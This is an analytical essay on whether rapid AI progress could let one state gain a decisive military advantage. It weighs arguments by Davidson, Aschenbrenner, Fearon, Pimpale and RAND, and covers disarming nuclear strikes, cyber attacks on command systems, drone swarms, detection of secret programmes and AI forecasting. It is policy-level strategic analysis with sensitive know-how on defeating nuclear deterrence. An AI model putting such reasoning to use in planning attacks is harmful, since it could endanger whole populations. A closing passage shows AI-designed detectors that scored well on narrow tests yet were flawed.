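Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues in *Accelerating tech progress + slow military procurement → cheap decisive strategic advantage* that slow procurement could leave armed forces vulnerable to a surprise attack. If technology advances 30 times faster than in recent history, armed forces that take three years to buy new equipment will have weapons that are 90 years out of date at the recent pace of progress (3 × 30, which he rounds to 100). Someone who skipped the usual procurement procedures could then defeat them cheaply. Davidson suggests that $10 billion might be enough to overmatch the US military, which spends about $1 trillion a year, and that the attacker could be a private company or a small group within the government.

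The danger is real, but the 90-year figure compares one side's weapons in service with the other side's newest technology. The attacker also has to build and test its weapons. If that takes three years as well, both sides field technology of the same age and the gap disappears. The attacker's lead depends on how much sooner it can field a new design than the defender can. At 30 times normal progress, an attacker that needs two years would be 30 years ahead, and one that needs a single year would be 60 years ahead.

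The cause of a delay therefore matters. If a rocket motor needs 18 months of testing, everyone who wants to build one faces that delay, but a less scrupulous rival could get ahead by skipping the paperwork, rigid requirements and budget cycles that slow others down. GAO's findings suggest that the United States has plenty of both kinds of delay.

The 30-fold pace is also an assumption, and it has to hold for the technologies that matter in the weapon. In the imaginary programme above, design became 100 times faster but the whole programme only 3.4 times faster. If military technology as a whole advanced 3.4 times faster, a three-year delay would leave an armed force about ten years behind. That could still be serious, but many armed forces already use equipment more than ten years old.

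Davidson does not show how he arrives at a hundredfold saving. $10 billion is not much more than the Air Force spent on its unfinished GPS control system, and it would buy about a hundred modern fighter aircraft, without pilots or bases. That force could win battles against 1930s aircraft but could hardly occupy a large country. The figure is more believable for weapons that need little physical production. A company with the best AI already has most of what it needs for cyberattacks and might be able to buy the parts for many drones, but it would have much more trouble hiding a missile factory.

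Davidson proposes three remedies: much faster procurement, probably with AI doing much of the work; slower technological progress until procurement has caught up; and better monitoring for secret weapons production. Faster procurement would close part of the gap, but if officials cut tests to speed it up, they would also field more weapons that did not work. They could start by removing delays unrelated to testing.

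Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, make a narrower claim that fits the evidence better. They write that a state could use very rapid AI progress to turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one. Their example is cyberspace, where an attacker has almost nothing to manufacture.

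## Could a breakthrough overturn the military balance?

A state that fielded a new weapon first would gain a decisive strategic advantage only if its rivals could not copy the weapon, counter it or deter its use. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known argument that superhuman AI would give a state this kind of advantage. He expects a state that leads in superintelligence by a couple of years to dominate every state without it, including those with nuclear weapons.

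### The argument premise by premise

Aschenbrenner's conclusion depends on six premises:

1. Superintelligence would be equivalent to billions of scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human ones and working day and night.
2. These AI researchers would compress a century of military technology into less than ten years.
3. Robots would take over physical labour, so the leader could also outproduce its rivals, with millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.
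4. One state would keep a lead in AI of a year or more.
5. A lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology is decisive in war.
6. Such a lead would also let a state destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them.

A century of progress in a decade is ten times the normal pace. At that pace, a state that got superintelligence two or three years before its rival would make 20 to 30 years of progress while the rival made two or three. But if slow tests and factories held the speed-up to 3.4 times, as in the imaginary weapons programme described earlier, the same head start would bring only seven to ten years of progress.

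Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months might be enough for a decisive military advantage if AI improved very rapidly, because superhuman hacking could shut down a rival's forces before anyone had built many new weapons. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or all the obstacles that could slow progress, but he thinks such an advantage would not require any godlike invention.

### The Gulf War as evidence

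The evidence for the fifth premise is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the US-led coalition barely matched it in numbers. The ground war still lasted only 100 hours. *Situational Awareness* puts the coalition's losses at 292 dead and 31 tanks, and Iraq's at 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. The coalition had guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, better sensors, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

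The coalition's lopsided victory in the 1991 Gulf War is good evidence that many ordinary improvements can add up to an overwhelming advantage without any wonder weapon. It is weaker evidence that technology alone was responsible. The coalition bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before attacking on the ground, and its troops were much better trained. US Marine units with tanks from the 1960s also suffered very light losses.

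The size of the lead is also debatable. Iraq's best tanks were a Soviet design from the early 1970s, less than 15 years older than the newest American ones, though most of its tanks were much older. Iraq was also far from a peer, and a very different opponent from what China would be. It had no nuclear weapons and no major ally willing to fight for it, and it let the coalition assemble next to its border for months.

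### Dominance above and below the nuclear level

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two outcomes that Aschenbrenner treats as one. They call a lead that leaves rivals' nuclear deterrents intact "subnuclear dominance." They suggest it might come from cyberweapons, devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, or a new generation of drones. A "strategic monopoly" would also defeat nuclear deterrence, so rivals would survive only at the leader's discretion.

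The Gulf War is evidence only about military dominance below the nuclear level, and so is the paper's comparison of a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors who defeated the Aztecs. Spanish technology was far from the only cause of that conquest, since Hernán Cortés had tens of thousands of Indigenous allies and smallpox killed many of the defenders. More importantly, the Aztecs, unlike a nuclear-armed country, had no means of destroying a city in their attacker's homeland.

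To get a strategic monopoly by force, a state would have to do three things at once: find the weapons its rival hides, mainly on submarines and mobile launchers; strike before the rival's leaders could launch the weapons in fixed positions; and intercept whatever survived. Alternatively, it could try to block the order to retaliate.

Aschenbrenner expects AI to enable better sensors that locate submarines and mobile launchers, huge numbers of tiny drones that sabotage nuclear forces from within, and automated factories that build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He also mentions entirely new kinds of technology that might switch off nuclear weapons from a distance, but he does not explain how this could work.

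### Why 99% is not enough

The attacker's odds are much worse with more targets than the ten submarines in the earlier calculation. With 300 separate targets and a 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all of them is only about 5%. For a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.965% per target, or about one failure in every 2,850 attempts.

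Missile defence makes the attacker's task easier. The last column of the table assumes that each surviving target launches one weapon and that the attacker's defences stop 90% of those weapons.

| Chance of destroying each target | Average number of survivors | Chance that at least one target survives | Chance that at least one weapon gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | Almost 100% | 95% |
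| 99% | 3 | 95% | 26% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 26% | 3% |
| 99.965% | 0.1 | 10% | 1% |

An attacker with a good defence could tolerate an imperfect strike. But assuming one weapon per target favours the attacker, because a single American missile submarine can carry about 90 warheads. If one submarine survived and fired them all, even a defence that stopped 99% of warheads would have a 60% chance of letting at least one through.

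Aschenbrenner's own example of missile defence illustrates the problem. In April 2024 Iran fired about 300 drones and missiles at Israel, and by Israel's account the defenders stopped 99% of them. That was a great success against conventional weapons, but if all 300 had been nuclear, about three would still have reached their targets.

The calculation wrongly treats the targets as independent. A sensor might find every submarine or, because of one hidden flaw, none of them. This correlation would raise the chance of complete success, but a failure would leave most of the rival's force intact. Small arsenals are also much more vulnerable. With only 20 targets and the same 99% chance of destroying each, the attacker would destroy them all 82% of the time.

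In a chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Stanford political scientist James Fearon argues that a country planning a disarming strike could not know its real chances of success. The strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse together, unlike air traffic control, which operators can observe and improve every day. AI might produce better models of the strike, but planners would have no real results to check them against.

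Ordinary statistics strengthen this objection. To be 95% confident that an attack's failure rate is no higher than 1 in 2,850, a planner would need about 8,500 realistic trials without a failure. An attacker could test individual missiles and sensors many times, but could never test them in a surprise attack on an enemy's actual submarines. A reckless leader might still accept an AI system's estimate without such testing.

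### A cyber first strike

An attacker might not have to destroy a rival's weapons if it could prevent their use. Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is what he calls a "splendid first cyber strike", adapting the Cold War term for a nuclear attack so successful that the victim cannot retaliate. He also asked senators to imagine an AI company whose next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers.

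A cyberattack might stop the victim from retaliating in cyberspace but leave its nuclear forces intact. To gain a strategic monopoly, the attacker would have to disable nuclear command systems or the weapons themselves. Fearon points out that the victim could eventually restore its communications, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government first. Damage to the weapons could last longer, but in principle the victim could repair or replace them too.

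Governments also prepare for a loss of contact. Each new British prime minister writes sealed letters to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, with instructions to follow if an attack has destroyed the government. Cutting those submarines off from London might therefore trigger retaliation rather than prevent it.

Fearon's main remedy is air-gapping, or keeping critical systems physically separate from outside networks. He would combine it with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, agrees that AI would have no reliable way around an air gap. He also notes in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that Russia has had every reason to use its best cyberweapons against Ukraine but has never come close to disabling the whole society.

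Neither point is conclusive. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, reached machines that had no internet connection. Russia's hackers were human, so their record is a poor guide to what a million expert AI programmers could do. But to carry out a disarming strike, the attacker would have to get into every relevant system, stay undetected, and disable them all at the same moment. The victim might also have closed off some of that access without the attacker noticing.

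A cyber first strike looks more plausible as a way to gain dominance below the nuclear level than as a way to disarm a nuclear power, because partial success would still be useful below that level. Disabling 90% of a country's power stations would be catastrophic, but an attacker that disabled 90% of a country's nuclear weapons might still lose its own largest cities to retaliation.

### Countermeasures that need no superintelligence

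Fearon uses "artificial general intelligence" to cover everything from current models to superintelligence, and he thinks none of it is likely to end mutual vulnerability to nuclear attack. His main reason is that the defender has many inexpensive ways to make a disarming strike harder, most of which require no advanced AI. It can send more submarines to sea, keep bombers airborne, build decoys and move launchers along randomly chosen routes, which even a superintelligence could not predict without observing the random choice.

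He also relays a suggestion for dealing with sensors that make the oceans transparent. The United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, where enemy navies could not hunt them. An attacker that had spent years learning to search the sea would then need a different way to attack.

The same reasoning applies to missile defence. An opponent can overwhelm a defence with more missiles, confuse it with decoys, or use missiles that change course unpredictably. It can also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo with a very long range, partly because it is concerned about American missile defences. Fearon therefore thinks that even a perfect shield against missiles would mainly encourage other means of delivery.

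Someone could always reply that superintelligence would defeat each new countermeasure too. Fearon compares this reply to Calvinball, the comic-strip game in which players make up the rules as they go. If AI can do anything that the laws of physics allow, then no policy could protect against it, and it would also be too dangerous to entrust to one's own government. This objection means that anyone who predicts a breakthrough should explain how it would get past the obvious countermeasures. It does not prove that AI could not find a surprising way to disarm a nuclear power.

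Fearon acknowledges that the countermeasures have drawbacks. Larger arsenals and forces on higher alert could make an accident or a mistaken launch more likely. Some measures, such as new submarines or torpedoes, take many years. A state could gain time for these with faster measures, such as dispersing launchers or sending more submarines to sea, which could take days or weeks.

### From an AI lead to a disarming strike in two to five years

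The most detailed argument on the other side is *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (2026), by the independent analyst Pimpale. He estimates that a country could acquire the ability to disarm its nuclear rivals two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. He describes his analysis as qualitative, since much of the necessary information is secret, so the estimate is an informed guess.

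Pimpale's scenario is set between 2032 and 2038. AI can do nearly all low-expertise office work and most programming, but it is not necessarily superintelligent. Either the United States or China is significantly ahead of the other, and both use AI in their defence industries. The necessary technologies, mainly satellite surveillance, missile defence and precise guidance, are already known but too expensive to deploy on the required scale, so the scenario depends on AI making them cheap rather than discovering new physics.

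He also assumes that the attack comes without warning in peacetime, when most nuclear weapons are in silos, ports, airfields and garrisons whose positions the attacker knows, and only a handful of submarines are hidden at sea. This assumption makes a large difference to how many weapons would survive. Fearon, by contrast, asks whether a strike could succeed against a state that has arranged its forces to survive one. Both could be right, because a rival might be vulnerable on an ordinary day but not during a crisis.

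Missile defence would have to improve more than any other part of Pimpale's scheme. By his figures, the United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55% chance of success. If it fired four at each incoming warhead, it would have a 96% chance of stopping each one, but it would run out of interceptors after 11 warheads, and there would still be a 37% chance that at least one of the 11 got through. This calculation ignores decoys. Pimpale thinks AI could cut costs enough to deploy thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit, several times the number of satellites now operating.

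Such a programme would face the production delays discussed in the previous section, and Pimpale accepts that it is an open question whether AI can greatly accelerate the design and manufacture of military hardware. The attacker might also have to disarm several countries at once. A Chinese strike on the United States, for instance, would have to account for British and French submarines, because both countries belong to NATO.

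Pimpale argues that the side with better AI could overcome countermeasures by improving its weapons faster than the defender could adapt. This depends on the size of the AI lead, and he deliberately does not say how large it must be. He puts the American lead over China at about seven months. A rival seven months behind would have strong AI of its own for most of the two to five years, and could use it to design decoys or find flaws in the attacker's systems.

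Pimpale attributes the small gaps between AI companies today to researchers who change jobs and take secrets with them, and he expects national security rules to restrict this. AI that helped build better AI could widen the gaps further. But Aschenbrenner warned in *Situational Awareness* that American laboratories had such poor security that China could easily steal their main algorithmic secrets, or even finished models. If security stayed that poor, neither country could rely on keeping a long lead.

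There is some precedent for a country coming close to overturning the military balance. According to Pimpale, a secret American study in 1983 indicated that, under generous assumptions, new missiles might destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. The US Navy could also track almost all Soviet missile submarines at the time. The United States did not attack, which suggests that near-perfect capability on paper may not persuade a government to take the risk. However, the United States also lacked a missile defence that could stop the surviving Soviet missiles.

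Pimpale thinks a country could persuade its rival to give in without attacking, by openly displaying its new forces. This would avoid a nuclear war but give the rival time to respond. He concedes that keeping the ability to retaliate is generally easier than preventing retaliation, and that a clean disarming strike may never become fully reliable. His estimate of two to five years is therefore best read as the time the leading country would need if nearly everything went well and its rival reacted slowly.

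### Three hundred aircraft against 950

The strong claim is more plausible in conventional war, where dominance would not require near-perfection. RAND's January 2026 study, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), divides warfare into competitions between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralised and decentralised command, and cyber offence and defence.

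ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, a news article on the study, describes the study's main example of quantity against quality. A side with 950 cheaper drones defeats a side with 300 superior autonomous fighter aircraft, even though each aircraft is nine times as lethal as a drone.

The result comes from Lanchester's square law, a model of combat from the First World War. It assumes that each side loses aircraft at a rate proportional to the number of enemy aircraft shooting at it. If *A* superior aircraft with lethality *a* fight *B* drones with lethality *b*, then

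*aA*² − *bB*²

stays constant throughout the battle, and the side with the larger term wins. The superior aircraft score 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones score 950², or 902,500. When the last superior aircraft falls, about 304 drones remain, which is the square root of the difference.

In this model, a larger force both does more damage and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets, so a force that is nine times as lethal can lose to one that is just over three times as large. ScienceBlog reports that a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost about 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter of a type the United States is already testing. If the same ratio applied here, the 950 drones would cost about as much as 202 of the superior aircraft, and the winning side would have spent about a third less than the losing side.

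However, the example depends on what "nine times" means. ScienceBlog describes the better aircraft as destroying nine enemies for every one lost. Under the square law, that would be true only if the two sides had equal numbers. With 300 against 950, the better aircraft would at first destroy fewer than three drones for each loss. If they destroyed nine for each loss throughout the battle, they would destroy all 950 drones and lose only about 106 aircraft.

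The square law also assumes that every aircraft can find and fire at the enemy. Losses in the Battle of Britain, the Pacific war and the Korean War did not follow the law, and massing aircraft helped less than it predicts. Drones that share sensor data might come closer to meeting the law's assumption than human pilots did, but this is not known. The example is more useful for showing why large numbers of cheap aircraft can matter than for predicting who would win.

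The outcome is also finely balanced. If the superior aircraft were 11 times as lethal instead of nine, they would win and keep about 89 aircraft. The figure of nine comes from the advantage of Germany's first jet fighter over the American P-51 Mustang in 1945, which RAND's analysts consider about as large a gap in quality as one could expect against a sophisticated opponent. Aschenbrenner would dispute this ceiling. In the Gulf War, the ratio of tank losses was almost 100 to 1, though Iraq was not a sophisticated opponent and aircraft destroyed many of its tanks. Under the square law, it would take ten times as many drones to break even against aircraft 100 times as lethal.

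The example suggests that inventing a superior weapon may be less useful than having the factories to make an adequate one in large numbers. It doesn't refute the case for AI-driven dominance, because if the same state led in both invention and production, as Aschenbrenner expects, it would have the better aircraft and the larger fleet.

### Hiding, command and cyber defence

In RAND's other three competitions, the weaker side also has ways to limit a technological lead. AI would help armed forces search satellite pictures and radio signals, but it could also run what RAND calls "fog of war machines". These would coordinate decoys, generate false radio traffic and move real forces when enemy satellites were not overhead.

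According to ScienceBlog, the study argues that hiding has a mathematical advantage because combining information from many sensors is "NP-hard", meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. Fearon makes a related argument about finding nuclear forces, but he takes it from a book by Edward Geist, who also co-wrote the RAND study, so the two sources are not independent on this point.

The argument is mathematically correct but limited in practice. Airlines and delivery companies get good answers to NP-hard scheduling problems every day, because they do not need a perfect solution to every possible case. Good guesses would also be enough for an attacker who only wanted to destroy most of an enemy's tanks, but not for a nuclear disarming strike. Lack of information is also a stronger limit than lack of computing power, since no AI can locate a launcher from data that does not distinguish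 it from a decoy.

The study predicts less change in command. AI would improve both headquarters and front-line units, but decisions would still need to be divided between them because they know different things. Its forecast for cyber defence is fairly optimistic. Attackers now need only one flaw among millions of lines of code, but AI could help programmers remove flaws before anyone used the software. However, an attacker who took over a defender's AI security system might gain access to everything it protects.

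Burdette and his co-authors advise the US armed forces to use AI for mass, deception, decentralised command and cyber resilience. All of these existed long before AI. A rival could therefore start adopting them without first matching the leader's inventions, but it would still need good AI and an organisation willing to change.

### Winning a battle and getting one's way

Weisiger expects AI to widen the gap between modern armed forces and those unprepared for modern war. He thinks the gain would be smaller against another advanced opponent, because any weapon that gave one side a large advantage would become the enemy's main target. In Ukraine, both sides countered drones with electronic jamming and simple nets. An AI-equipped force would have to keep replacing what it lost, so its success would depend partly on supply.

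He also doubts that greater intelligence can make war safe for the attacker. Germany outwitted France in 1940, but its plan was a gamble that could have ended with the German spearhead cut off and surrounded. An AI system might find the best gamble available but could still lose. New military AI might also have blind spots that the enemy could exploit.

Fearon is more willing to accept that one side could have a short period of conventional dominance. He thinks an attacker could benefit greatly if it alone had AI that could disable the enemy's command and sensors while protecting its own. His example is a Chinese attack on American forces at the start of a war over Taiwan. Over the longer term, he expects AI to favour defenders because attackers must cross open ground under accurate fire.

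Nuclear weapons would limit what even a crushing conventional victory could achieve. Fearon compares war between states without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side may win if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it very dangerous to invade.

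Weisiger doubts that even a reliable nuclear monopoly would let a country win its everyday disputes. Nuclear powers have often struggled against opponents without nuclear weapons, and the United States failed to establish the governments it wanted in Afghanistan and Iraq despite its huge military superiority. He thinks people under occupation might resist harder if they dismissed every message from the occupier as AI propaganda.

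These wars are relevant, but they depended on human soldiers and on voters who grew tired of the fighting. *Situational Awareness* describes a state with millions of robotic police, constant surveillance and no risk of mutiny. Such a state could hold territory with far fewer casualties than the United States suffered in Iraq, and might not need the population's cooperation. But it would first have to build the robots, so this danger would probably come later in an industrial explosion rather than as an immediate result of one surprising weapon.

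### The premises that carry the dispute

Fearon intends his argument to apply even to superintelligence, and Weisiger accepts that AI could bring significant military benefits. Both could therefore accept a forecast of a century of technological progress in ten years and still reject the idea of a strategic monopoly, so the main disagreement is not about the speed of AI research.

Aschenbrenner's case for subnuclear dominance depends mainly on one state keeping its lead in AI and being able to turn designs into large numbers of weapons before rivals adapt. If both conditions hold, the case is strong, particularly when the rivals have no nuclear weapons. A lead of a few months would be much less useful unless the weapon was software or existing factories could make it.

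A strategic monopoly also requires a nearly perfect strike, enough confidence to order it, and a rival that leaves its forces exposed. On present evidence, a state is unlikely to achieve all of this within a few years against the United States, Russia or China. A country with a small arsenal and few places to hide it could be in much greater danger. Even for the largest powers, the peacetime surprise attack that Pimpale describes deserves more attention than Fearon gives it, because most of their weapons are not on alert on an ordinary day.

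Pimpale and Fearon agree that a state that believed its nuclear forces were becoming vulnerable would take countermeasures, such as spreading those forces out or building more of them. Fearon thinks these measures would work, while Pimpale thinks they might come too late. Which of them is right depends largely on how early the threatened state realises what its rival can do.

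## Could rivals, or the makers themselves, see it coming?

Rivals would probably notice a new missile or submarine before it was ready, because its makers have to build and test it in the physical world. Rivals might get no warning of a new cyberweapon. Weapons research done by AI could also surprise the makers themselves, who may not understand why a design works or know what their AI agents are doing.

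### What outsiders can observe

A conventional weapons programme usually leaves traces long before anyone uses the weapon. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Photographs of China's J-20 stealth fighter on a runway appeared online more than six years before it entered service. In 2021 civilian researchers looking through commercial satellite pictures found more than 100 missile silos that China was still building.

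| Source of signs | What outsiders may notice | How AI could weaken the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Computing centres | Buildings, power lines and cooling equipment | The same machines can do civilian work |
| Purchases | Orders for unusual materials and instruments | Early research needs only ordinary chips and electricity |
| Staff | Recruitment, defectors, and scientists who stop publishing | A few people can supervise thousands of agents |
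| Test ranges | Launches, closed airspace, radio signals and debris | Simulation replaces some of the tests |
| Factories | New buildings, suppliers and freight traffic | Software needs no factory, and small drones can use existing ones |
| Deployments | New bases, units and training exercises | Code and small weapons are easy to store out of sight |

Large computing centres are easy to find, but it is hard to tell what they are being used for. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites an estimate that the world's largest class of data centres had a total capacity of 36 gigawatts in 2024. At 100 megawatts each, that would be 360 centres. The median expert in the institute's survey expected 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, or 920 centres of that size. An analyst can estimate from a satellite picture how much power a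 centre uses, but not whether it is running customer service chatbots or designing a submarine sensor.

Counting chips can be misleading too. Langan Riekhof and Lin blame the shock over DeepSeek partly on an assumption that the best AI always needs the best hardware. US export controls had limited China's access to advanced chips, so its engineers tailored their software closely to the chips they had. This technique was decades old but had fallen out of favour as computing power got cheaper.

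AI research could get through the idea, design and simulation stages with few outward signs. Outsiders know about the fusion-design agents at Los Alamos and Livermore only because the researchers published papers. A weapons laboratory could run similar agents on a computer it already owns, without buying anything unusual or recruiting any famous scientists. The first clear sign of a physical weapon might be a prototype or a test flight. With a cyberweapon, the first sign might be the attack itself. Generous and colleagues worry that the victim might not be able to tell who was responsible.

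### How much warning is enough

A defender has enough warning if it can detect a programme and develop a countermeasure before its rival finishes the weapon. Its margin is

programme time − detection time − countermeasure time

Suppose a rival's programme takes 12 years, the defender detects it in year 4, and a countermeasure takes six years to develop. The defender then has eight years left, so the countermeasure is ready two years before the rival's weapon. The table compares this with a two-year programme.

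| Case | Programme | Detection | Countermeasure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow programme | 12 years | 4 years | 6 years | 2 years early |
| Fast programme | 2 years | 1 year | 3 years | 2 years late |
| Fast programme, detected on the first day | 2 years | None | 3 years | 1 year late |
| Fast programme, countermeasure no faster than before | 2 years | 1 year | 6 years | 5 years late |

In the second case, the defender detects the programme in a quarter of the time and develops its countermeasure in half the time, but it is still late because the rival works six times faster. Even if a spy reported the programme on its first day, the defender would finish a year late, so better intelligence would not be enough. To finish on time, the defender would have to start at least a year before its rival.

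A country might be able to anticipate a surprise weapon if it prepared for a whole class of threats. Generous and colleagues say that warning about a class of threats is often easier than working out how to create one. For instance, a navy could prepare for someone learning to find its submarines, even if it doesn't know how they would do it.

For physical weapons, the best time to look may be during testing. In one of the faster versions of the imaginary weapons programme discussed earlier, design took two weeks, testing one year and production two and a half years. Suppose a countermeasure takes three years to build. A defender that noticed the first test would have three and a half years, which is enough time. If it noticed only the start of production, it would finish six months late. Spying on the design work would give it only two more weeks of warning than noticing the first test.

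### When states hide a weapon and when they show it

A secret weapon cannot deter anyone. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) illustrates this with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country, but has not yet told the Americans. Most weapons, such as tanks, still work after an enemy learns about them, but others may not. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret, because the Soviet navy could have responded by making its submarines quieter. A spy ring gave the secret away, and the United States needed years to recover even part of its ability to track them.

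Earlier research mostly concluded that states have little reason to reveal secret military capabilities. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that this is too simple, because a state in a long peacetime competition may gain politically from looking strong. They expect a state to reveal a capability that others could duplicate and that its rival might struggle to counter, and to hide one that is unique and easy to counter. Their detailed case study of Cold War submarine hunting supports these predictions, but it covers only one kind of capability.

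Their earlier essay gives an example of each choice. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. It apparently kept the programme quiet because the Soviet Union could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. But after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States released intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that Moscow was lying. Other countries could intercept such messages too, and Soviet air defence forces were likely to be slow to change their procedures.

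By this reasoning, a state would hide an AI-discovered flaw in a rival's command network, because the rival could repair the flaw if it knew about it. The state might openly display thousands of missile interceptors, which would be hard to hide and would still work after the rival learned of them. The weapons that leave the fewest physical traces therefore also tend to be the ones their owners have most reason to keep secret. The decision would be harder if the rival had similar AI. The rival might soon find the same flaw, which makes secrecy less valuable, but its AI could also help it repair the flaw faster, so the state would lose its advantage sooner if it disclosed the flaw.

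A state can also show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft were effective but reportedly fed it false technical information. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth aircraft. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends this kind of partial disclosure. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, adds that it can provoke rivals to spend money on defences against something they only partly understand.

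Partial disclosure may work less well if the rival has AI agents that can search for the same method. The hardest part of a speculative search is deciding whether to commit resources to it, and announcing that a method exists would settle that question. Knowing that an atomic bomb would work helped Soviet scientists similarly.

Secrecy also causes problems for the state that keeps it. Green and Long describe classified war games in which many participants could not know the details of the most secret weapons and had to trust that they existed and would work. One participant called this "magic pixie dust". Holmes points out that a weapon may perform badly if its users have never practised with it in realistic conditions. If a state hid an AI-designed weapon well enough to surprise its enemy, its own commanders could therefore also be surprised by how it performed.

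### How well experts forecast AI

According to Generous and colleagues, no theory predicts what breakthroughs 100,000 AI agents could make on a supercomputer. American scientists could once judge what foreign scientists might achieve from their own work, because everyone relied on the same science and faced similar limits of talent and time. Generous and colleagues doubt that this method still works.

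Experts have had trouble predicting even the progress of AI, which is a much easier task than predicting the weapons it might develop. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how well the best model would do on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter on the institute's article pointed out that this was five problems out of 15, so the jump may look bigger than it was.

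The institute's next test of this kind had a similar result. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey on the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave almost the same forecast. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

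Forecasters do not underestimate every technology. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 forecasts that 169 people made in 2022. Both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in climate technology.

Some forecasters have made the opposite mistake and expected AI to advance faster than it did. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own widely read scenario of very fast progress, *AI 2027*. On quantitative measures, AI had advanced at about 65% of the pace they predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months. Developments they expected within six months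 typically took six to 18 months. So although these leaders have an interest in selling AI, a government planning for surprise should probably give their forecasts more weight than it would like to.

AI may become a useful forecaster. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a major forecasting competition, for the first time. But an intelligence agency would often need to ask conditional questions, such as how likely a rival is to find its submarines if the rival devotes a supercomputer to the problem. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier. Somebody also has to write the questions, and they cannot ask about a weapon they have not imagined.

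### Designs that work before anyone understands them

In a peer-reviewed astronomy study, AI found designs that experts had not anticipated. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023), which *Physical Review X* published in 2025, describes a search for better ways to detect gravitational waves, the tiny ripples in space-time from events such as colliding black holes. Existing detectors send laser light down two long arms and compare what comes back. Just ten mirrors and beam splitters can be arranged in more than 100 million ways.

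The researchers simulated a grid of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters that could form a vast range of layouts depending on its settings. Their program, Urania, started with thousands of mostly random settings, improved them step by step, and removed any parts that made no difference. It used about 1.5 million processor-hours, or about six days on 10,000 processors if the work divided evenly. It went long periods with almost no improvement, then suddenly found a better strategy.

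In simulation, at least 50 of the designs beat a planned next-generation detector, even after the researchers had tuned that detector's settings for each task. Co-author Rana Adhikari had led the team that optimised the existing LIGO detectors. He told Quanta Magazine in *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that the first designs were "really not comprehensible by people" and that he would have called one of them ridiculous if a student had proposed it. The team took months to work out that this design used an extra three-kilometre-long ring, probably to reduce noise through a principle that Russian physicists had described decades earlier. *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, says that many of the program's tricks are still completely alien to the researchers.

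Urania was a numerical search program, much less general than today's AI agents, and it discovered no new physics. Nobody has yet built any of the detectors it designed. But other software from Krenn's group designed a quantum optics experiment that looked so odd that Krenn was convinced it was wrong. A team led by a physicist at Nanjing University built the experiment, and it worked.

Two problems in the detector project also show that a design can score well on a test and still be seriously flawed. Krenn and colleagues checked each design at 100 frequencies. When they used fewer, the program produced designs that were extremely sensitive at exactly those frequencies but useless as general detectors. They also left heat-related noise out of the main search, and later found that some of the simplified designs had unacceptable amounts of it. They recognised both problems because they already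 knew what a good detector had to do.

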